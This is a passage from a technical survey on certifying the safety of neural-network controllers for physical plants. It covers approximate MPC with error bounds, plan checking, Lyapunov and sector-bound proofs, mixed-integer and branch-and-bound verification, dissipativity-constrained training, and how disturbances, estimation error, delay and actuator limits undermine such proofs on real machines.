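The number of training points needed for coverage grows exponentially with the number of states. The reactor has four states, and its 6.4 million points correspond to about 50 per dimension. The planner takes 20.73 milliseconds per point on average, so solving for all of them takes about 37 hours on one processor. At the same density, a fifth state would require about 320 million points and 77 days, and a ten-state quadrotor would require about 10¹⁷ points.

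Better training can reduce the required density somewhat, though the growth with dimension remains exponential. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier version of the method that also used the planner's sensitivities, which describe how its input changes with the state. On a simulated pendulum, this lowered the network's Lipschitz constant and brought its behavior closer to the planner's.

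Allowing a larger error also reduces the number of points, but the tightening then removes more of the operating range. Alsmeier and colleagues' second example is a drone that moves only vertically, with altitude and speed as its states. They allowed an error of 3 newtons in a thrust range of 60 newtons, and a network with three layers of 16 neurons was accurate enough. But the planner computes 30 steps ahead without assuming corrective feedback, and by the last steps the tightening removes 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range. A ten-step plan would reduce these losses to about 6% and 7%, but it would cover only half a second of flight.

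Yu and colleagues instead allowed only a small error, which left the planner's feasible region almost unchanged. But they needed a network with eight hidden layers and 6 million samples for a two-state system, and about 9% of the validation runs still exceeded the error bound.

### Checking each plan and keeping a safe one

An engineer can drop the uniform error bound if the controller checks the network's output while it runs. In Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, the network outputs a whole plan, and the controller also stores an earlier plan that it knows to be safe. At each step, the controller does the following:

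1. It simulates the network's plan with the plant model and checks that the plan meets the limits and ends in the terminal set.
2. If the plan passes and costs no more than the stored one, the controller adopts it. Otherwise it uses the stored plan.
3. It applies the first input of the chosen plan and stores the rest, with the terminal controller's input added at the end.

As an example, the scalar plant starts at x = 1 without disturbances, and the terminal set is [−0.5, 0.5]. The stored plan applies inputs of −0.5 and then −0.4, which take the state to 0.7 and then 0.44. If the network proposes 0 and then −0.6, the first predicted state is 1.2, so the controller rejects the proposal and applies −0.5 from the stored plan. It then stores −0.4 followed by −0.31, the terminal controller's input at 0.44.

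The predictive filters in the previous section search for a backup plan by optimization, whereas this method needs only one simulation. The proof holds for any network, so the controller would be safe even if the network's weights were random, although it would then mostly replay stored plans.

Hose and colleagues tested the method on a two-state reactor and a ten-state quadrotor near a wall. Without the check, the networks kept the systems within their limits in 99.9% of reactor runs and 84.8% of quadrotor runs. With the check, all runs were safe. In one flight without the check, the network produced valid plans for 0.6 seconds, but the quadrotor later hit the wall. With the check, the controller used its stored plan for three steps and the quadrotor avoided the wall.

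The controller fell back on the stored plan in 49% of steps on the reactor and 8% on the quadrotor. On the reactor, it did so almost always because the stored plan had a lower objective value. On the quadrotor, most of the network's rejected plans violated a state limit. The quadrotor's network was trained on 9.6 million plans, equivalent to about five points per dimension, which is far too few for a coverage proof.

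The method requires a safe plan at the start and an exact model. In the scalar example, a plan that predicts a next state of exactly 1 passes the check, but a disturbance of 0.1 then takes the state past its limit. Hose and colleagues train their networks on a planner with tightened limits, but they do so to get more plans accepted. They leave errors in the plant model to future work.

Wang and colleagues note that finding the first safe plan may itself require solving the original planning problem. They repair the network's plan instead. Their procedure linearizes the plant around that plan, finds the nearest plan that meets the linearized model's limits, and repeats this up to ten times. For two connected water tanks, only 38.6% of the network's plans were valid before the repair, even though the test used the training states. The repair raised this to 99.9%. Their proof that the repair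 converges requires the network's plan to be close enough to a valid one at the start, and their model has no disturbances.

### When the extra speed is needed

These methods are all meant to save computing time. The table compares the average time per decision with the time available between two inputs, both in milliseconds.

| Plant | Time available | Planner | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
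| Reactor, Hertneck and colleagues | 100 | 710 | 3 |
| Two-state benchmark, Yu and colleagues | 100 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Four-state reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues | 30,000 | 20.73 | 0.59 |
| Vertical drone, Alsmeier and colleagues | 50 | 41.8 | 0.52 |
| Quadrotor, Hose and colleagues | 100 | over 1,500 | 0.21, with check |
| Water tanks, Wang and colleagues | 1,400 | 140 | 1.3, with repair |

The measurements come from different computers and software, so they can't be compared between rows. Within each row, they show whether the planner was fast enough to control the plant without the network. It was too slow for Hertneck and colleagues' reactor and for the quadrotor. It was fast enough on average for the vertical drone, but its slowest decision took 214 milliseconds, four times as long as the available time, while the network never took more than 2 milliseconds.

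In the other three cases, the planner ran on average at least ten times as fast as necessary on a desktop or laptop computer. A network is useful in these cases only if the machine has a much slower processor. Otherwise the engineer can run the robust planner directly, without having to bound an approximation error or tighten the constraints to allow for it.

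## Can an already trained network be certified in the feedback loop?

An engineer may need to certify a finished network that was not trained to imitate a robust controller. Its weights are fixed, so the closed loop x⁺ = f(x, π(x), w) is known except for the disturbance w, and one can search directly for an invariant set or a Lyapunov function. If the search succeeds, the network can run without a filter or a planner. The search is difficult when the network has many nonlinear units, and the available methods differ mainly in how they handle these units.

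### Separating the activations from the linear parts

A feedforward network alternates between two operations. It multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix and adds constants, then applies an activation function, such as ReLU or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), to each number separately. Let v list the inputs of all activations in the network and z their outputs. Everything else is linear:

v = N₁x + N₂z + b₁, u = N₃z + b₂, and zᵢ = φ(vᵢ) for each unit i.

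The plant and the linear parts of the network form one linear system, and the activations are treated like the uncertain components in robust control. The engineer replaces the exact formula for φ with a bound on it. The proof then covers every function that satisfies the bound, including φ itself.

A sector bound places the graph of φ between two straight lines through zero, with slopes α and β. As a single inequality, this is

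(z − αv)(βv − z) ≥ 0.

Both tanh and ReLU satisfy the sector bound with α = 0 and β = 1. If the network has constant terms, v and z are deviations from their values at the target. A slope bound limits how much φ can change between any two inputs, which helps when comparing two runs of a system. Both bounds are quadratic constraints, so the S-procedure can add them to a Lyapunov condition, with one non-negative weight per unit.

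### One tanh unit

Suppose the running example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, has the one-unit network u = −0.8 tanh(x). With V(x) = x² and no disturbance, the engineer looks for a weight λ ≥ 0 such that

(1.2x − 0.8z)² − x² + λ(z − αx)(βx − z) < 0

for all x and z that are not both zero. The last term is non-negative for the true z = tanh(x), so if the sum is negative, V falls.

With the sector [0, 1], no λ works, because at z = 0 the left-hand side is 0.44x², which is positive for every λ. This happens because the sector also contains the function that always outputs zero, and the plant is unstable without control. Any network of the form above has the same problem if the plant is unstable and the bounds allow all the network's activations to output zero at once.

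A local bound solves the problem. For |x| ≤ 1, the ratio tanh(x)/x lies between 0.76 and 1. With α = 0.76, β = 1 and λ = 1, the left-hand side becomes

−0.32x² − 0.16xz − 0.36z²,

which is negative for all x and z that are not both zero. The disturbance is easy to add here. The closed-loop coefficient lies between 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.592, so from any start in [−1, 1] the next state is within 0.692 of zero. The input never exceeds 0.61, so both limits hold for ever.

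The local bound must hold throughout the certified set. Without this check, the same arithmetic with the coefficient 0.592 would wrongly imply that [−10, 10] is invariant. At x = 10, the network outputs about −0.8 and the next state is 11.2, which is outside the interval.

With several states, the engineer assumes a range |vᵢ| ≤ v̄ᵢ for each unit in the first layer and requires

WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ v̄ᵢ²,

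where Wᵢ is the unit's row of weights and P describes the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. This condition has the same form as a state limit and keeps the whole ellipsoid inside the assumed ranges. Ranges for later layers follow from those of the first.

Narrow ranges for the activation inputs make the proof easier but limit the size of the ellipsoid. For tanh, the proof is easier because the sector is tighter near zero. Its lower slope is 0.997 for inputs within 0.1 of zero, 0.76 within 1 and 0.33 within 3. A ReLU unit keeps the full sector [0, 1] unless the range lies entirely on one side of its kink.

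### Plants with uncertain matrices

For a fixed network, the unknowns in the Lyapunov condition are P and the weights λᵢ. Both enter linearly, so certifying the network this way is an LMI problem. Yin, Seiler and Arcak proved a stability theorem of this kind for a known plant. Zhang and Xu's *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (2025) extended it to plants in which each entry of A and B lies in a known interval.

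Zhang and Xu first use the Schur complement to make the condition linear in A and B, so that checking the extreme matrices is enough. With n states and m inputs, there can be 2^(n(n+m)) of these. To avoid listing them, they derive three smaller sufficient conditions, prove that if any one can be satisfied then all three can, and recommend the one with the fewest unknowns.

Their largest example is a chain of four carts joined by springs and dampers, with eight states and four inputs. The stiffness and damping coefficients may each differ by 5% from their nominal values. The controller is a network with two layers of 16 tanh units, trained to approximate MPC. The recommended condition took 0.32 seconds, while the vertex test had not finished after three hours. For three carts, the recommended condition took 0.17 seconds and the vertex test took 673 seconds, and the region certified by the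 recommended condition was only 0.7% smaller.

The result guarantees convergence to the target from every starting state in the ellipsoid, for every model in the intervals, even if the model changes from step to step. But it covers only errors that vanish at the target, because the plant has no additive disturbance.

The certified region can also be small. Zhang and Xu's other example is an inverted pendulum whose length is uncertain by 2%, controlled by a network with two layers of 32 units trained by reinforcement learning. They let the first-layer inputs vary by at most 0.1, and the certified ellipse has an area of 1.56 in a permitted box of area 60. Because the motor's torque is limited, some states in the rest of the box may be unrecoverable, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to conservatism.

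### Exact output ranges with binary variables

Sector bounds discard information about each unit. For ReLU networks one can keep all of it, because a ReLU unit has only two modes: it outputs either its input v or zero. A binary variable t selects the mode through four linear inequalities:

z ≥ v, z ≤ v + Mt, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ M(1 − t),

where M is larger than any value that can occur. With t = 0 they force z = v, and with t = 1 they force z = 0. Finding the largest output of the network over a polytope of states then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimization in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. This is called output-range analysis.

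*Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) adds the plant's equation to the program. For each face of a polytope S, the solver finds how far the next state can go in that face's direction. If no state in S leads beyond any face, S is invariant, so the limits hold at every future step. The paper also shows how to add two ReLU layers that clip the network's output to the actuator limits, so the verified network includes the clipping.

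Proving convergence takes a longer calculation. Near the target no unit changes mode, so the network is exactly linear there. Karg and Lucia slightly adjust the weights of the last layer, without retraining, so that this linear law equals the linear-quadratic regulator, which minimizes a quadratic cost. They then compute the states the loop can reach after six steps from any start in S, and find that all of them lie in a small invariant set where the linear law applies. In their simulation, the original network followed nearly the same path but did not settle exactly at the target.

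The example has two states, one input and a network with a single hidden layer of ten units, and S is a ten-sided polygon. (The paper calls the plant a double integrator, but its printed matrix describes an undamped oscillator.) The ten units have at most 1,024 combinations of modes at each step, and up to 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, over six steps. Solvers rule out most combinations without examining each one, but the worst-case effort grows exponentially with the number of units and steps.

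The model in this example is exact and has no disturbance. An additive disturbance with linear limits could enter the program as one more continuous unknown. Uncertain entries of A and B would multiply the state and make the program nonlinear, but for the one-step test, repeating the calculation at each vertex of the set of possible A and B would be enough.

### Reachable sets and branch-and-bound

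Reachability analysis follows a set of states forward in time. At each step, it computes a set that is certain to contain every possible next state. If these sets stay within the limits for 50 steps, the guarantee covers only those steps. Extending it to all later steps requires one of the sets to lie inside a set already known to be invariant, as in Karg and Lucia's six-step calculation.

Simple bounds can make the computed sets far too large. In the one-unit example, if x is in [−1, 1], then 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and the network's output lies between −0.61 and 0.61. Adding these ranges and the disturbance gives a bound of 1.91 on the size of the next state, but the true maximum is 0.69. The calculation doesn't account for the network's output always having the opposite sign to x.

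Branch-and-bound verification reduces this error by dividing the set of states. With two halves, [−1, 0] and [0, 1], the bound falls to 1.3, which is still too large, so each half is divided again. On [0.5, 1] the network's output is at most −0.8 tanh(0.5) = −0.37, and the next state is at most 1.2 − 0.37 + 0.1 = 0.93. The other three pieces give no larger values, so the proof is complete. A good program divides only the pieces that fail. But if every piece needed the same division along each axis, the four pieces for one state variable would become 16 for two variables and about a million for ten.

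This approach suits certificates with complicated shapes. In Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, the network is the Lyapunov function, and the control law, where there is one, is linear. A domain of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to its target. Here it must do so within the state limits and for every disturbance sequence. The method builds up a certified part of this domain in stages:

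1. Find a small ellipsoid around the target for which standard Lyapunov analysis proves convergence.
2. Enlarge the ellipsoid as far as a verification program can confirm that its Lyapunov function still falls.
3. Train a network ω(x) to approximate a function whose level sets describe the whole domain.
4. Choose two levels, ω₁ < ω₂. Verify that all states with ω ≤ ω₁ lie in the ellipsoid and cannot jump above ω₂ in one step.
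5. Verify that between the two levels ω falls by at least a fixed amount at each step, and that the limits hold.

Every run that starts below ω₂ must then reach the ellipsoid in a finite number of steps. Sampling helps find suitable values for the levels, but the guarantee comes only from the verification program, α,β-CROWN.

Serry and colleagues tested four systems with two or three states. The largest was a rod with an uncertain pivot position and limits on its angle, speed, torque and rate of change of torque. Its certificate network had two layers of 30 tanh units. Verification under the full disturbance took 20 to 43 seconds on a data-center graphics processor. Preparing the training data and training the network took much longer, about 22 minutes for the rod. In all four examples the disturbance vanishes at the target, although the theory also allows convergence to a larger invariant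 set. Serry and colleagues note that finding the small initial region is much harder in that case.

Sum-of-squares programming is an older way to obtain shapes other than ellipsoids. It proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as the term (2.5x − 0.5w)² did for an interval in the design of the robust gain. Finding suitable squares is again an LMI, and solving it can produce a polynomial Lyapunov function whose level set is certified for all future steps. But Serry and colleagues point out that the method requires polynomial dynamics, which none of their four examples has. A tanh network is not polynomial either, so the engineer must first bound its activations by polynomials. A ReLU unit can be described exactly by polynomial constraints (z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0), but each unit adds a variable. With ten states and 60 units, a degree-four polynomial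 in all 70 variables leads to an LMI whose matrix has 2,556 rows.

### Comparing the network with a trusted loop

Another option is to prove that the network's loop stays close to a loop that engineers already trust. Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach, called Keep-Close, in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*. The analysis tracks the difference between the two loops, which starts at zero because both loops start in the same state.

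Let y be the output of the uncertain plant under the network π, and ŷ the output of the reference loop under its controller π*. The difference between the two control inputs is

π(y) − π*(ŷ) = [π(y) − π(ŷ)] + [π(ŷ) − π*(ŷ)].

The first bracket is at most the network's steepest slope times the distance between the outputs, so a slope bound covers it. The second bracket is the approximation error, but only at outputs of the reference loop, which the engineer can compute in advance. Both enter an LMI as bounded uncertainties. The result is a number γ such that

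‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ √(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the integral of the squared signal over all time. If γ is below 1, it follows that ‖y − ŷ‖ is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times ‖ŷ‖.

For a simulated robot arm with one joint, Zenati and colleagues treat the difference between the angle and its sine as a sector-bounded error, which is valid within 90 degrees of the target. They read the bound on the approximation error, 0.2, from a plotted curve. The LMI gives a bound of γ = 0.0567 on the ratio, which limits the deviation from the reference to at most 12% of the reference signal, measured by the integral. In two simulated runs the ratio peaked at about 0.045 and 0.051, so the bound is only 11% above the higher peak.

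Like the H∞ bound on accumulated cost, this measure does not limit the deviation at any single moment. If the reference angle stays at 1 radian for ten seconds, the inequality would allow an error of 1.2 radians for a tenth of a second. Zenati and colleagues also prove a theorem that bounds the peak, but the software they used could not compute that bound for the arm. The arm's certificate therefore supports a claim about tracking accuracy, but guaranteeing a limit on the angle would require the peak bound. Zenati and Aouf (2026) published the method in a journal under the same title, with the arm and a simulated Apollo lander as case studies.

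### Training the network and its certificate together

All these methods can fail after the training is finished. Junnarkar and colleagues avoid this by requiring a certificate throughout training. Their certificate is dissipativity, a generalization of the Lyapunov condition. It requires a non-negative storage function S with

S(x(T)) − S(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ s(d, e) dt for every T ≥ 0,

where d is the disturbance, e is an output of interest and s is a supply rate that the designer chooses. With s = 0, the storage function can never rise, which gives stability. With s = γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖², the disturbance is amplified by at most γ in the integral sense.

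The network's weights are now unknowns too, and the condition multiplies them by both the matrix P in S(x) = xᵀPx and the λᵢ in the sector bounds. These products make the set of solutions non-convex, so a local search can get stuck. In the linear design, the substitution Y = KQ removed the corresponding product. Junnarkar and colleagues use a larger change of variables, which Scherer and colleagues developed for H∞ control, and treat the products as new unknowns. For fixed bounds on the plant's uncertainty, the condition becomes an LMI, and the weights can be computed from its solution. The controller must have as many internal states as the plant.

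Training then alternates between improving the reward and restoring the certificate:

1. A reinforcement-learning step changes the weights.
2. With these weights fixed, an LMI checks whether some P and λᵢ certify them. If so, training continues.
3. Otherwise, a projection in the new variables finds a nearby certified controller, together with its P and λᵢ.
4. With that P and those λᵢ fixed, a second projection finds the certified weights closest to the ones from step 1.

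The controller also has a linear path from measurement to input that bypasses the activations, so it can stabilize an unstable plant even under the global sector [0, 1], which the one-unit network could not do.

In simulations of an inverted pendulum, the reward penalized only control effort. Networks trained without the constraint learned to get the best reward by outputting zero and letting the pendulum fall. The certified network kept the pendulum stable with about a tenth of the penalty of a linear controller with the same guarantee. The proof uses a bound on the sine of the angle that holds within 180 degrees of upright, so it applies to starting states for which the storage function guarantees that the angle stays in that range.

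The second plant was a flexible rod on a cart, with four states. Junnarkar and colleagues certified the network on a simpler two-state model with a rigid rod, plus an uncertainty large enough to cover the flexible rod. They guaranteed a disturbance gain of at most 0.99. The certified network earned almost as much reward as the same type of network without the constraint, and far more than the linear controller.

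They also tried replacing the projections with a penalty for violating the condition. This worked on the pendulum, but on the rod it earned only about a quarter of the reward, and smaller penalties produced networks that failed the final check.

The time needed to compute the projections limits the size of the network. It can grow with the sixth power of the combined number of plant states and activations, so doubling both can multiply it by 64. On the pendulum, the normalized cost rose from 0.00 with eight activations to 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32, because training became unstable. Projecting only every 20th step saved time but raised the normalized cost from 0.02 to 0.23.

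### Should the certificate come during or after training?

The table compares the main methods by what they prove and how large a problem they have handled. All the examples are simulations.

| Method | What is proved | Region and horizon | Largest example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sector bounds, Zhang and Xu | convergence for all matrices in given intervals | ellipsoid, all future steps | 8 states, 32 activations |
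| Mixed-integer programs, Karg and Lucia | limits and convergence for an exact model | polygon, all future steps | 2 states, 10 activations |
| Branch-and-bound, Serry and colleagues | limits and convergence under disturbances | level set of a network, all future steps | 3 states, linear controller |
| Dissipativity, Junnarkar and colleagues | stability or a bound on disturbance gain | where the plant's bounds hold, all future times | 4 states (2 in the certified model), 16 activations |

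Analysis after training lets the engineer choose the architecture and training method freely. It also takes less computation, because the program solves the certification problem once instead of after every training step. Zhang and Xu certified a pendulum controller with 64 activations in about half a second, whereas joint training on a similar pendulum had difficulty with 32. Imposing a certificate during training restricts the choice to networks that one particular proof can cover, which will exclude some safe networks that perform better.

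If certification is left until after training, the search for a certificate may fail. Ordinary training does nothing to keep activations in the range where their bounds are tight, or to make the loop's safe region resemble an ellipsoid. If the search does fail, an engineer can narrow the region, divide it more finely, try another type of certificate or retrain the network, but won't know beforehand which of these will help.

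A network can be safe even when the search for a certificate fails. The one-unit network is safe on [−1, 1], yet no λ could certify it with the global sector bound, and the first two rounds of branch-and-bound also failed. Serry and colleagues found the same on larger systems. They also trained certificate networks without accounting for disturbances, and in two of three comparisons these could not be verified under the full disturbance. Ellipsoids passed the test on the same systems, so the loops were safe on those regions and the failures came from the proposed certificates.

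Showing that a network is unsafe requires a counterexample, which is a permitted starting state and a disturbance sequence that lead to a violation. Exact methods can find one. For the faulty network that outputs 0 at x = 0.9, a mixed-integer program would return a state like x = 0.9, from which the next state exceeds 1. The engineer still has to check which condition is violated. If the next state leaves the candidate set S but stays within the limits, S was a poor choice and a different set may work.

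If the machine cannot run a safety filter and the network is small enough for the projections, joint training is safer because every accepted update comes with a certificate. For a larger network, or one trained by someone else, analysis after training may be the only option. That search may not find a certificate, so it is sensible to keep a safety filter in reserve.

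## What makes a valid certificate fail on a real machine?

A certificate proves a statement about a model, and a real machine can differ from that model in ways the proof does not cover. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) lists state-estimation error, delay, external disturbances, unmodeled dynamics and actuator limits as effects that can make a controller less safe on hardware. Rounding and wear can do the same. Each of these invalidates a particular step of the proof, and most have a known fix that reduces the operating range somewhat.

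### Disturbances outside W

An invariance proof uses the bound on the disturbance w to show that the next state stays in the safe set. If w exceeds the bound, whether the state stays in the set depends on the control input. In the running example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the linear law applies u = −0.7 at x = 1. The next state is 0.5 + w, which stays within the limit of 1 for |w| up to 0.5, five times the design bound. The whole interval [−1, 1] is also invariant for disturbances up to 0.5.

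A network with a filter designed for |w| ≤ 0.1 may apply −0.3 at x = 1. The next state is then 0.9 + w, which exceeds the limit if w is above 0.1. The certificate is equally valid for the linear law and the filtered network, but the filter allows the network to use up the margin that the linear law leaves for larger disturbances.

The table shows how far a single assumption can fail at x = 1 before the next state can exceed 1. In each row, the other assumptions hold.

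| Assumption | Linear law, u = −0.7x | Filtered network at the edge of its safe set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the disturbance | up to 0.5 | up to 0.1 |
| Coefficient of x, assumed to be 1.2 | up to 1.6 | up to 1.2 |
| Share of the commanded input that the actuator delivers | at least 43% | 100% |
| Sensor reading below the true state | by up to 0.57 | no error allowed |

The engineer can fix this by designing the filter for a larger disturbance than expected. With a bound of 0.5, the safe inputs at x = 1 run from −1 to −0.7, and the filtered network tolerates as much disturbance as the linear law. But the larger bound limits the network to inputs of at most 0.5 at x = 0, instead of 0.9.

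### What input-to-state stability still gives

Input-to-state stability limits how far the state can go when a disturbance leaves W. For the linear loop, the bound |x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + 2 × (largest |w|) doesn't depend on the designer's choice of W. A steady disturbance of 0.6 can push the state to 1.2, which is 0.2 past the limit. Once the disturbance is back within 0.1, the next state is at most 0.7, which is within the limit again.

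This property holds only for moderate disturbances because the actuator has a limit. Beyond x = 1.43, the linear law's command exceeds that limit. A steady disturbance above 0.714 pushes the state past this point, and from there it grows without bound.

A filtered network may not recover as well as the linear law. If the network always proposes 0.2 and the disturbance stays at 0.3, the filter still finds an input that brings the undisturbed prediction down to 0.9, so the state remains at 1.2 for as long as the disturbance lasts. The state would settle at 0.6 under the linear law.

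*Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) presents a way to design neural controllers that remain stable despite model errors. The plant must be stable already or stabilized by a base controller. In the running example, the base controller is −0.7x and the network adds a correction v, so x⁺ = 0.5x + v + w. The network receives the difference between the measured state and the model's prediction. If the model is exact, this difference is w, which the network's actions can't influence, so any stable network leaves the loop stable.

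If the true coefficient is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the difference also contains 0.1x, and the network's actions do affect what it receives. Suppose its correction is at most g times the largest difference so far. Starting from zero, the largest state X and the largest disturbance D satisfy

X ≤ 0.6X + g(0.1X + D) + D, so X ≤ (1 + g)D/(0.4 − 0.1g) for g < 4.

With D = 0.1, the bound is 0.25 without the network and 0.67 with g = 1. Reducing g therefore compensates for a less accurate model, but it also gives the network less influence. Furieri and colleagues prove the general result for nonlinear plants, and *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) extends the approach to controllers that receive noisy measurements instead of the full state. These results guarantee stability but do not enforce limits on the state.

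### Acting on an estimated state

The safe action sets so far assume the controller knows the true state x, but a real controller only has an estimate x̂. Suppose x = 1 and the sensor reads 0.95. The filter then allows an input of −0.24, and the next state can reach 1.06. If the reading can be wrong by 0.05, the filter must tighten its bound by 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.06, from |1.2x̂ + u| ≤ 0.9 to |1.2x̂ + u| ≤ 0.84.

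Often the sensors measure only part of the state, such as position but not speed, and an estimator reconstructs the rest from a model. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) notes that a feasible plan then guarantees that the estimated state stays within the limits, but does not directly guarantee this for the true state. The usual fix is to include the estimation error in the tube around the plan.

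In *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019) account for estimation error in linear plants. They compute one robust invariant set for both the estimation error x − x̂ and the control error x̂ − x̄, where x is the true state, x̂ is its estimate and x̄ is the planned state. The planner tightens its limits by the largest total deviation in this set. If the errors start in the set and the first plan is feasible, the true state stays within the original limits at every later step.

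As an example, suppose the measurement is y = x + v with |v| ≤ 0.05, and the estimator predicts x̂⁺ = 1.2y + u. Its error is w − 1.2v, which is at most 0.16. With feedback of −0.7 times the control error, the total deviation e = x − x̄ follows

e⁺ = 0.5e + 0.7(x − x̂) + w,

so it stays within (0.7 × 0.16 + 0.1)/0.5 = 0.424. With perfect measurements it would stay within 0.2. The planned state must therefore remain within 0.576 of zero instead of 0.8. Bounding the two errors one after the other would give 0.66, because that calculation ignores that they partly cancel.

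With this method, planning takes no more computation than with perfect measurements. But a fixed tube always allows for the worst estimation error, even when the estimate is good. *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (2021) instead uses error bounds that the controller computes during operation.

Safety filters need a similar correction. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) adds a margin to the filter's condition, and this margin grows with the error bound and the size of the input. In a Segway simulation where the estimated position was always 0.4 meters too low, the true position left the safe set after three seconds with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with the added margin.

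The correction can make a robot too cautious if it requires an input that is safe for every state consistent with the estimate. When an obstacle may lie slightly to the left or slightly to the right, no steering direction meets this requirement. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) therefore take the worst case only over the part of the condition that doesn't depend on the input, and evaluate the input's effect only at the estimate. This leaves one term of the proof uncovered, but the program can check afterwards whether the chosen input is safe for all possible states. A faster version replaces the worst-case calculation with a network and loses the formal guarantee.

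Each of these filters was tested in 1,000 runs on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. At a high level of estimation error, an ordinary filter was unsafe in 17.7% of runs, and three earlier corrected filters were unsafe in 3.8% to 15.7%. A filter that covered every possible state had no unsafe runs, but it failed to reach the goal in time in 2% of runs and took 45 milliseconds per step. The two new filters were safe in every run and took 2.3 and 0.6 milliseconds per step.

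Rober and colleagues also tested the learned filter on a four-legged robot that had to pass two obstacles. The robot's odometry underestimated the distance traveled by up to 18%, and they added a sideways bias of 15 centimeters. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten runs with an ordinary filter and in none of ten with the learned one. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The filter also received an error bound chosen to cover the drift and the added bias, and choosing that bound would be difficult on a robot whose bias is unknown.

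### Delay and motion between samples

The proof assumes that an input computed at state x acts on the plant at state x. Suppose the filter approves an input of 0.3 at x = 0.5, which is safe because the next state is at most 1. If this input arrives one step late, when the state has reached 1, the following state is 1.5 plus the disturbance. With the same delay, the linear law keeps the state only within about 0.59 of zero in the long run, instead of 0.2.

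The controller can compensate for the delay by predicting the state at the time when the input will take effect. This reduces the radius from 0.59 to 0.34, but can't reduce it to 0.2 because the prediction does not include the latest disturbance. With longer delays, more disturbances act on the state before the controller can react. With a delay of six steps, these disturbances can move the state by 1.29, so no controller can guarantee the limit of 1.

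*Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) certifies local stability under any input delay for neural controllers and plants with uncertain matrices. No such certificate can exist for a plant that is unstable on its own, such as the running example, because the plant gets no new feedback during the delay, which can be arbitrarily long. For a known delay, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) builds the safe set from a backup controller that also updates its input only at sampling times.

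A discrete-time proof also does not cover the state between samples. Suppose a cart must stay below position 1 and the controller acts once a second. At one sample, the cart is at 0.95 and moving toward the limit at speed 1. The controller applies a deceleration of 2, and one second later the cart is back at 0.95, moving away from the limit. Both samples satisfy the limit, but the cart reaches 1.2 halfway between them.

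If the acceleration is at most a and the sampling time is T, the position between two samples can exceed the higher sampled position by at most aT²/8. In the example this margin is 0.25, so the controller must keep the sampled positions below 0.75. Sampling twice as often divides the margin by four. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds such a margin to the sampled condition and proves safety at all times. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) keeps the condition unchanged and proves that the state stays in a slightly larger set if the error from holding the input is small enough.

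### Actuators that do not deliver the command

Some certificates hold only if the actuator delivers its full strength. With the weaker actuator, |u| ≤ 0.2, the largest invariant interval was [−0.5, 0.5], and at x = 0.5 the only safe input was −0.2. If wear reduces the maximum to 0.19, the next state can be 0.51. A steady disturbance of 0.1 then takes the state past 1 at the 14th step, even with the strongest available correction. Certifying the plant for 0.19 from the beginning prevents this failure but shrinks the interval to [−0.45, 0.45], so allowing for a 5% loss of actuator strength reduces the operating range by 10%.

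Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, found that a published safety proof for adaptive cruise control assumes the brakes deliver exactly the maximum deceleration. Its rule allows a car to keep accelerating as long as full braking could still avoid a crash, so slightly weaker braking could lead to one. They changed the rule and proved the new one safe despite errors in the acceleration. An existing network with 256 ReLU units also passed verification under the new rule, which took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when acceleration errors were ignored.

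More caution does not always help. In another example, a robot can stop or drive toward a wall but cannot reverse. No matter how early it stops, small errors in its speed can add up until it touches the wall. The rule becomes robust only if the robot can also reverse.

A limit on how fast the actuator can change causes a different failure. In the running example, suppose the input can change by at most 0.3 per step. The filter allows an input of 0.3 at x = 0.5, and the state reaches 1. Staying safe now requires an input of −0.3 or less, but the actuator can only get down to 0 in one step, so the next state is at least 1.1. To prevent this, the designer adds the previous input to the state and computes a safe set for the pair. This makes the design problem larger and excludes some combinations of state and input that looked safe before.

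The model can include partial faults as additional vertices. If the actuator delivers only half of each command, the closed loop under the controller −0.7x becomes 0.85x + w, and the interval [−1, 1] is still invariant. This approach cannot cover a complete failure because the plant is unstable without control. If the actuator fails completely at x = 0.5 and there is no disturbance, a second actuator has three steps to take over before the state passes its limit.

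### Rounding and solver tolerance

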